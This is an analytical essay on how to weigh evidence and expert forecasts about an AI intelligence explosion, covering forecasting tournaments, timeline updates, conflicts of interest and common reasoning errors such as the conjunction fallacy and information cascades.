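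Kirgis and colleagues also explain why AI-written papers that pass peer review are weaker evidence than they seem. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. Even a system that rarely does good research is therefore fairly likely to get a paper accepted, so an acceptance has a low likelihood ratio.

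### Experiments that would bear on r

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and that the best next step is to run experiments. One proposal is to randomly assign AI researchers different amounts of computing power and count the improvements each group finds. If groups with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as many as the others, labor could largely replace experiments. If they found almost none, a software loop would soon run short of chips. Another proposal is to test how many methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two models. A third would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

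These results would have much higher likelihood ratios than the automation figures, because the two hypotheses predict different outcomes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that r exceeds 1 with chips held fixed. She also thinks the groups with small budgets would have a 60% chance of doing well if r exceeds 1, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. Success would raise her credence that r exceeds 1 to about 73%, and failure would lower it to about 24%. No report that "AI now does X% of our research" could move her credence that far.

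The obstacle is cost, because testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies also hold the data on research spending that outsiders would need to estimate r better, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it. Even a well-run experiment would measure the returns only at today's level of software, with human researchers or early agents doing the work, so Ord's caution would still apply beyond that level.

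## How much weight forecasters deserve

Until someone runs experiments on r, most people who want a probability for an intelligence explosion will take one from someone who has thought about it longer. That makes sense only if the forecast carries information about the outcome, and knowing a lot about AI doesn't guarantee that.

### When a forecast is evidence

A forecast is evidence for a claim if the forecaster would be more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a researcher predicts an intelligence explosion by 2040. If she would predict this in 60% of the worlds where one happens by then and in 15% of the others, her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4. If she would predict it whether or not it was going to happen, the ratio is 1, however well she understands the subject.

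The ratio also depends on what the listener already knows. If the researcher relies on an argument the listener has already weighed, her agreement is evidence only that the argument persuades informed people. A hundred forecasters who have all read the same article may provide little more evidence than one. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes many people changing their minds together. In October 2025 AI agents had a poor reputation, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take a decade to make them work. By December, after one new model, he and tens of thousands of other programmers thought the opposite. Yet an index that combines 40 benchmarks had been rising at about the same fast pace since September 2024. The programmers had all learned something real about coding agents from the same few products.

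To estimate how informative a forecaster is, we would like to see how her earlier forecasts turned out. Few records of this kind exist for forecasts that look decades ahead.

### Forecasts that have come due

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when people would create AI. They argued that strong theoretical reasons exist to expect such predictions to be poor, and they found that the experts contradicted one another. The paper became better known for a second finding, that expert predictions looked just like non-expert ones. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that their public dataset didn't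 separate experts from non-experts.

Experts still contradict each other. If their predicted dates are decades apart, most of them must be wrong by years or decades, so a single expert's forecast is of little use. But the study no longer gives any reason to think that AI researchers know no more than non-experts.

Collections of published predictions also overrepresent enthusiasts. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that we should discount today's AI forecasts because people have repeatedly overhyped AI. The famous early predictions were too optimistic, but they came from a handful of people. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and most of the computer scientists who answered did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but Armstrong and Sotala's dataset seems to count the whole survey as one prediction.

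Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to grade because he attached dates to them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the technology of 2009, 2019 and later years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the book as one of five case studies. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited judged only about half correct, and in a later round they judged more than half of the predictions for 2019 to be false. Getting half right after ten years is respectable for such specific claims, but the gap between the two sets of grades is a good reason not to let forecasters grade themselves. We can't infer much from either score about Kurzweil's singularity, since someone can be good at predicting which gadgets will sell and still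 be wrong about what happens when machines do research.

In the longest formal test, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored probabilities that political experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can still help after decades, at least on some subjects, a more hopeful result than Tetlock's earlier finding that accuracy fell toward chance within about five years. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. A forecaster could do well on borders by nearly always predicting no change, and the same habit would make her miss an intelligence explosion.

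### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October that tried to improve long-range forecasts by having people with different strengths argue with each other. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts over a year or two, and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were meant to lead the groups to agree.

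They did not agree. The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| By 2100 | Median expert in the field | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

These are forecasts of disaster, and an intelligence explosion could happen without one, but the tournament is still relevant as the most thorough attempt so far to settle this kind of disagreement by discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument did not materially move either side. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes's rule requires, but less so if they were looking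 for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

Some participants gave a more mundane explanation. In a comment on the Institute's announcement, one wrote that his team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Written comments between strangers may be a bad way to change anyone's mind, in which case the failure is weak evidence about whether the arguments were good.

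The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. So the gap between the two groups' forecasts partly reflects whom the organizers recruited.

A survey after the tournament suggests that the superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what AGI would do once it existed. The superforecasters who answered had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and gave 1% when told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The two questions were not worded identically, but assuming AGI seems to have narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold.

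Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given different examples to guide them. A staff member of the Institute thought this affected the tournament less, because the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody has tested how much less. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, so an effect one-thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

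### What the first results showed

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
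| Score on MMLU (questions from 57 academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing each expert figure by the corresponding superforecaster figure gives likelihood ratios between about 2 and 4 in the experts' favor. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that assumes the results are independent. They are far from independent because the same advances in language models produced all of them, so the fair combined ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

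The climate questions weaken the experts' case further. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Perhaps experts expect rapid progress in their own fields, and this happened to be right for AI.

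Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts clearly beat the typical participant, but not the trend line. For a number for next year, a median or a trend is therefore a better choice than a favorite forecaster.

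Short-term accuracy did not show whom to trust about 2100, although the organizers had hoped it would. When they divided participants into four groups by accuracy, views on long-term risk were much the same in each, and every correlation between accuracy and those views was close to zero. One reason is that the most and least worried participants had largely agreed about the near future, so short-term results could do little to favor either group.

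### Scoring forecasts before the outcome

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and near-term events that could stand in for distant ones are hard to find. Researchers have tried several ways to address these problems.

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organizers could score those predictions as soon as everyone had answered. The idea is that if the others are thoughtful, the best way to predict their forecast is to work out the right answer. Participants who scored well gave lower probabilities of disaster, but this may be weaker support for the skeptics than it seems.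 The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They may have been better at this because they belong to a small community whose members often compare notes.

The method also can't detect an error that everyone shares. In 2022 a participant might have been sure that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025. To score well, she would still have had to predict that superforecasters would put the chance at about 2%.

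Consistency checks reveal answers that can't all be right. One participant recalled a teammate who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. If someone thinks an explosion requires full automation of AI research, and gives automation by 2035 a 25% chance, she can't consistently give an explosion by 2035 a 30% chance. These checks identify careless forecasters before any outcome is known. But a careful optimist and a careful pessimist will both pass them, so the checks can't settle their disagreement.

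Conditional trees are more promising for that purpose. Forecasters start from the distant claim and propose nearer events that might bear on it. For each event, they estimate the probability of the distant claim if the event happens and if it doesn't. The organizers keep the events that would change people's minds most and that have a reasonable chance of happening. To settle a dispute, they look for events to which the two camps assign different probabilities and that would bring their long-term views closer together. The remaining events can then branch into further ones, forming a tree.

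### How far one answer should move each side

Suppose a believer and a skeptic disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen by 2035. As a test, they agree to ask whether outside evaluators will find, by the end of 2027, that AI has at least tripled the pace of progress at a leading company. Before anyone knows the answer, each writes down how likely a yes would be if an explosion were coming and how likely it would be if one weren't. The numbers in this example are invented.

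| | Believer | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in an explosion by 2035 | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of a yes if an explosion is coming | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of a yes if it isn't | 20% | 5% |
| Overall chance of a yes | 36% | 7% |
| Credence after a yes | 67% | 34% |
| Credence after a no | 25% | 2.7% |

A yes has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the believer and 10 for the skeptic, who thinks such a speed-up would be very unusual without an explosion on the way. Her credence rises almost sevenfold, but the believer's rises too, so the gap between them only narrows from 35 points to 32. A no narrows it to 22 points, mostly because the believer's credence falls.

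Each side also expects the test to move the other toward its own view. The believer expects the skeptic's credence to rise from 5% to 14% on average, which is the mean of her two possible credences after the test, weighted by his probabilities of a yes and a no. By the same calculation, the skeptic expects the believer's credence to fall from 40% to 28%. Neither expects their own credence to change on average, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Both therefore have a reason to agree to the test, which is rare in arguments about the distant future.

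Most questions people argue about are much worse. For example, a question about how much of a company's code AI systems will write would barely change either of their views.

Writing the numbers down in advance also stops people from deciding afterwards that the result is what they had expected all along.

### What forecasters said in 2026

Forecasters still disagreed widely in 2026, partly because they were answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who will answer questions about AI for three years. In the early results, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed.

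The panel's questions need careful reading. Some ask what share of panelists will later choose a certain description of AI progress. The Institute at first reported those answers as if they were probabilities that the description would be true, then corrected the report after readers complained.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of that automation, though they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

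The interviews are good evidence of how informed people reason, but poor evidence of how many share a given view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found some invitees by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and others by asking participants whom else to interview. People who consider the subject silly were probably less likely to write such papers or accept an invitation.

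In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. By then its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date for an intelligence explosion to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year.

The group later graded the scenario and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. The group's own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most for an explosion, was only 17% of what it had predicted. Someone from the group's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's figure. Revenue is good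 evidence that AI is useful, but a product can sell well without doing any AI research.

By then the group had moved its dates both earlier and later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened the group's timelines slightly and said they felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

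Three months later, they changed their minds sharply in response to a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that, unless people deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning a system that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI.

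In the post's subtitle they predict an intelligence explosion in 2027, which is a stronger claim than the forecast supports. Such a system would automate the research, but progress would still have to accelerate afterwards, which depends on r. They give a lower probability, between 35% and 65%, that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They checked the forecast with several simple extrapolations and with their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate. The results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because the methods share data. The adjusted model takes METR's estimate as given, two of the others extend trends in what AI companies report about themselves, and one assumes that software alone can sustain an explosion. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the results are wrong for the same reason.

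METR treats its estimate as rough and would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a multiplicative scale, AI's share of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Its share across METR's range is roughly 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the low end of that would be unremarkable.

In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose a reader trusted that forecast completely, and thought METR would report such a speed-up half the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After METR's report, she should give the speed-up a probability of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.096), or about 17%, and conclude that METR had probably overestimated it. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was wrong, though they say they could not firmly establish why it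 failed. Their conclusion is reasonable if they had never trusted the model much, but in that case their readers shouldn't have trusted it much either.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says people should have made much of this update months earlier, since the companies had already been describing their internal pace. Someone who could have predicted METR's finding should not have changed his forecast much when it came out.

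The strongest disagreement comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not published equally detailed figures, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic is ahead. They could also be measuring different things, since a company can speed up many small tasks with AI without being able to hand over long ones. Comparable measurements from all three companies would resolve more of this dispute than another survey of opinions.

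### Experts with a stake in the answer

The people best placed to observe AI research mostly work for companies that profit if others believe AI is advancing quickly, because that belief attracts investors and staff. Academics may prefer to think that the companies' methods will stop producing progress, and people who have built careers on warning about AI also have something to lose if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The divide that Field and colleagues found between company and academic researchers could come from better information inside the companies, or from the kinds of people who choose to work there.

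A forecast is less informative, though not worthless, when the forecaster gains from making it, and forecasts that go against the forecaster's own interests deserve the most weight. Suppose an independent expert would predict an explosion 70% of the time if one were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 70/20, or 3.5. An executive who gains from the same prediction might make it 95% of the time if an explosion were coming and 70% of the time if it weren't, which gives a ratio of less than 1.4. But if the executive says that no explosion is coming, the ratio is 5/30, or one-sixth, which is strong evidence against one.

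An outsider can also help by stating exactly what an interested party has predicted. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, then makes the prediction precise enough to test by setting out what would have to happen along the way. It also explains why the prediction will probably be wrong. Someone who distrusts both organizations can still check whether the intermediate steps happen.

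Forecasters have interests too. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute summarized a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would outperform them on the Institute's own benchmark, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argued that the summary was wrong to call their answers "bullish" and didn't match the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it would rather AI didn't replace them soon, while the Institute benefits from attention to its benchmark. In this case, readers can check the summary against the full report instead of deciding whom to trust.

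Outsiders usually can't see AI companies' internal data, so it is better to ask insiders what they have observed than what they predict. A researcher's estimate that an explosion will begin in 2028 combines her observations with her hopes and her employer's outlook. If she instead reports how long her last ten projects took with AI and how long similar ones took before, other people can draw their own conclusions and colleagues can contradict her. METR's report is valuable, even though its central figure is a rough guess, because METR studied Anthropic from the inside and has no AI models of its own to sell.

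## How the hypothesis shapes belief

Besides evidence and financial interest, a short argument can change what people believe about an intelligence explosion. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute, the research organization Yudkowsky co-founded, changed his mind in about 2010 after reading a single paragraph containing Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong that it "ran me over like a train". The conclusion seemed "clearly true" to him because it followed directly from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, accepted that an explosion was likely if science kept advancing, and spent the next month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. Then he quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley to work on the problem.

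A user called XiXiDu asked what prior could be strong enough for one paragraph of ordinary prose to have this effect, and what data could ever surprise someone who held the belief. These questions are fair by Yudkowsky's own standard. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that nobody reaches a well-calibrated belief of 99% without some combination of good priors and strong evidence, which he described as a law rather than a demand.

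### Learning a fact and noticing an implication

Another user, Giles, answered that "update" was the wrong word, because Good's paragraph had only drawn Muehlhauser's attention to an inconsistency in his beliefs and had given him no evidence.

Reasoning can properly change a credence even without new observations. Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that 3,339,799 is prime. About one number in fifteen of that size is prime. This one ends in 9, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and the chance rises to about one in six. Its digits add up to 43, so 3 doesn't divide it either, which raises the chance to about one in four. Her estimate is now better than the one she started with, and she has used only arithmetic to improve it.

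A person who notices an implication of her beliefs still has to decide which belief to change. Suppose she is 80% sure of each of three premises that together imply an intelligence explosion. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 60%, so she should give the explosion at least 40%. If she had been giving it 5%, her probabilities are inconsistent. She can either raise the 5% to 40% or lower each premise to 68%. Muehlhauser's account covers only the first option. One commenter warned that making beliefs consistent can make them less accurate, and pointed out that physicists keep both general relativity and quantum mechanics although the two conflict.

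Muehlhauser also didn't say which of his beliefs implied an explosion. Good's paragraph leaves out how large and how fast the later improvements would be, so either Muehlhauser already had a view about that or he didn't notice the gap. Another commenter asked what he had found in his week of looking for counterarguments, and readers would have learned more from the answer than from his conclusion.

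### Errors that favor belief

A vivid argument gives its conclusion an advantage over rivals that the reader hasn't thought about. Yudkowsky calls this privileging the hypothesis. His example is a murder in a city of a million people. The police have no clues, but a detective suggests investigating one resident he picked for no reason, though anyone else is as likely to have done it. Raising the odds on one suspect from a million to one against to even takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million, while going from there to 95% takes a ratio of only 19. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to justify singling out a suspect in the first place, and the detective has none.

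Good's hypothesis is in a better position than that suspect, because he gave a reason to consider it. But once machines do AI research, the pace of progress might fall, stay the same, double, or rise a hundredfold. Someone who considers only the last possibility and can't rule it out may give it a probability of about 50%. If she had considered the others in the same way, her four probabilities would have added up to 200%.

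A related error is to judge a prediction more probable because it is more detailed. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events happening can't be more probable than the suspension happening with or without an invasion. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension.

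This is the conjunction fallacy. No participant saw both descriptions, so nobody openly contradicted themselves. The invasion gave the analysts a cause for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. But the invasion was also an added requirement, so it should have lowered their estimate. In the experiments on doctors, the extra detail listed different ways for an outcome to happen, so it should have left the total probability unchanged.

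It is easy to make the same mistake with scenarios about AI. "A spy steals a leading model, two governments race to automate AI research, and an intelligence explosion follows by 2032" sounds more plausible than "an intelligence explosion happens by 2032", but it is less probable. Added detail makes skeptical forecasts sound more plausible too. A forecast in which investors panic, data center construction stops and AI progress stalls can't be more probable than the stall alone.

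Some people also treat a thought experiment as though it were a test. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen imagined measurements on two separated particles to argue that quantum mechanics was incomplete. They had found a real conflict between the theory and some very natural assumptions about the world. When physicists later ran experiments of this kind, the results agreed with quantum mechanics, so at least one of the assumptions was false. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen had identified the right question, but their intuition about the answer was wrong.

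The story of computers that keep doubling their own speed has the same limitation. It assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the computers, and imagining it repeatedly cannot show whether that is true. Similarly, someone can picture a million tireless AI researchers in detail and still not know whether they would run out of chips for their experiments.

### Errors that favor dismissal

People often reject the hypothesis because it sounds like science fiction. Strangeness is a reasonable basis for a low prior, since most strange claims are false, but how strange a claim sounds depends mostly on what a person is used to. Many eighteenth-century scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as peasants' tales. After thousands of stones fell near the French town of L'Aigle in 1803, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot interviewed witnesses, mapped where the stones had landed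 and convinced his colleagues that stones did fall from the sky.

Strangeness is also too crude a measure for ranking claims by plausibility. XiXiDu listed antimatter weapons, planet-eating black holes from particle accelerators, aliens and string theory, and said he lacked the education to tell them apart from an intelligence explosion. Another user replied that these ideas are implausible to very different degrees and for different reasons. For example, antimatter would explode, but nobody can make enough of it for a weapon. Physicists have specific arguments that accelerator black holes, if they formed, would do no harm. A person who can't follow such arguments may have to rely on experts, as XiXiDu proposed, but the claims aren't all equally doubtful just because they feel equally odd to her.

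Past false alarms are another popular reason for dismissal, but they are mainly evidence about how reliable such predictions are. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong, and so were many others after him. If enthusiasts promise human-level AI within twenty years in every decade, whatever the state of the field, their next promise has a likelihood ratio of 1. That is a reason to ignore the promise, but not evidence that human-level AI will never arrive.

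In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread beyond one army base. Anyone who concluded from this that pandemic warnings were always hype was badly prepared for COVID-19 in 2020.

The years without human-level AI count against its early arrival, but Davidson's formula already includes them. Someone who uses the formula and then lowers its estimate further because past predictions failed is counting the same years twice.

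### The charge of faith

Some critics say that belief in a singularity is faith. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the philosophical case in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012). A fideist believes something without adequate support from argument or observation. They considered claims about important, unseen events far off in time, such as the miracles of Christianity, and asked what could justify believing them. They concluded that the case for a singularity meets neither the rationalist standard of proof from secure premises nor the empiricist standard of observation. They did not claim that the singularity won't happen.

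One objection to Chalmers's first premise, that human-level AI will exist, is that it isn't certain. Human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer, for instance if they could complete infinitely many steps of a calculation. Few cognitive scientists think so, but the idea is logically consistent. This objection works well against Good's "unquestionably" and Muehlhauser's "clearly true", but it has little force against someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance, because that person isn't claiming the premises are certain.

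Vinge answered in the same book that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. People who plan for new technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He noted that his critics had themselves proposed a milestone, a machine that could write a program from a simple function in mathematical notation. Language models now do this routinely. Their success is only weak evidence about whether progress will explode, but it shows that the hypothesis, unlike a belief in a miracle, has intermediate steps that people can check.

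On LessWrong, a commenter in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* complained that if the Bringsjords thought the singularity improbable, they should simply argue against it. That misses part of the Bringsjords' point, since a belief can be true and still be held for no good reason. But to show that a particular person believes on faith, a critic has to examine that person's reasons, not just the subject of the belief.

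Other critics start from the hypothesis's resemblance to religion. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, also in 2012, compared the hope of living forever as software with the doctrine of resurrection, and suggested that fear of death helps explain both. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agreed about the resemblance but thought it could be explained without fear of death, because even atheists grow up surrounded by the idea of an afterlife. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the belief that computers will soon become transcendently intelligent to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and notes that other approaches are common in Japan. Geraci and Robinson summarize Geraci's argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil took the structure of their predictions from texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

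Proudfoot accepts the usual reply that a claim's resemblance to religion has no bearing on whether it is true, and she says in a note that her argument doesn't falsify the singularity hypothesis. But the resemblance does affect how much other people's belief should count as evidence. If Western audiences would find the idea attractive whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is very weak evidence for it. This doesn't make measurements of returns to research effort any less informative. The resemblance is also closest for immortality and uploaded minds, which are not part of the claim that Chan and colleagues discuss. That claim is that AI research would speed up until the chips ran out.

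Muehlhauser was about right on how much a believer's psychology should count. In *My Own Story*, a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he imagined a critic saying that he had grown up expecting the return of Christ, lost his faith and needed a new epic purpose. He answered that this would be "psychologizing" and wouldn't address the evidence about an intelligence explosion. But he granted that facts about his psychology were some evidence about how far readers should trust him.

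### From "if" to "when"

People can also come to believe a hypothesis by discussing its consequences. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann accused writers on the ethics of nanotechnology of doing this. He said they start a sentence with an "if" about a technology that may never exist, move on to a consequence that supposedly needs attention now, and by the end treat the technology as inevitable. He called this "foreshortening the conditional".

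His clearest example concerns aging. If doctors could ever stop aging, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. This hypothetical question then becomes the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. He also quotes a newspaper article that called brain implants and lifespans of 110 years "anything but" far-fetched. The writer had not consulted cognitive scientists or medical researchers, and offered no support except that people were making these predictions.

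The mistake is to confuse the probability of B given A with the probability of B. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that AI systems will take over AI research by 2035, an 80% chance of an intelligence explosion if they do, and no chance of one if they don't. Her overall probability of an explosion is 20%. After a long discussion of what governments should do once AI systems have taken over AI research, she may remember only the 80%.

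Nordmann compared claims about speculative technology with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if present warming continues. People who hear that warning ask whether the trend will continue and whether anyone can stop it, which are questions about the present. He thought writers who make claims about speculative technology skip such questions. For an intelligence explosion, asking them means studying how much AI speeds up research now and how much computing power limits it.

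Nordmann also complained that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on incredible futures. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that likelihood isn't all that matters, because even a very improbable outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. She is right, and her point is compatible with his main one. Someone who prepares for a 2% risk still needs to remember that it is 2%, or she will prepare too much for it and too little for everything else.

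His own examples have a mixed record. One idea he thought premature was that machines connected to the brain might threaten mental privacy, but in 2024 Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data. Another was that molecular manufacturing would bring global abundance, and there is still no sign of that.

Max More, a transhumanist himself, objected to treating the singularity as inevitable. In a 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, he worried that people would see it as a form of salvation and feel no responsibility for the future, especially if they expected it to arrive at a fixed time through other people's work. Kurzweil had argued in 2001 that technology as a whole follows smooth exponential curves, even though nobody can predict which projects will succeed.

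Smooth curves of technological progress depend on people's choices, so they don't make an outcome inevitable. As Nordmann observes, the computer industry used Moore's law as a roadmap, which made the law partly self-fulfilling. Companies could have spent less, and governments could have intervened. Muehlhauser's list of what he realized after reading Good includes the belief that technology will swamp "purely social factors". Good's paragraph doesn't imply this claim about politics, and someone who accepts it without separate evidence will underrate the chance that people slow AI research down.

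### Belief at second hand

Muehlhauser was a popular blogger on atheism before he wrote about AI. In *My Own Story* he describes readers who had thought the singularity "pretty kooky" but reconsidered because he took it seriously, and who then followed him to LessWrong. They had a reason to trust him, since he had a record of changing his mind in response to arguments. But he had based his own view on Good's paragraph and then mostly on Yudkowsky's writing, so the beliefs of readers who relied on him shouldn't be counted as independent judgments.

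Economists call an extreme form of this an information cascade. Suppose people announce one after another whether they believe a claim that starts out 50% likely to be true. Each has a private reason that points the right way two times out of three, and anyone who finds the reasons evenly balanced follows her own. If the first two people say yes, the third should say yes even if her own reason points to no, because their two reasons outweigh her one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so no announcement after the second adds information about the claim.

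The first two people are both right 4/9 of the time and both wrong 1/9 of the time. If they disagree, their reasons cancel out and the next two people start over. A unanimous crowd that forms this way is therefore wrong one time in five, even if it contains a thousand people. If the same thousand had written down their answers before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong.

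Real communities aren't this simple, because people exchange arguments as well as verdicts and some members enjoy disagreeing. But people who find the central argument unconvincing also tend to leave or never join, so agreement among the members is partly a result of who joined and stayed.

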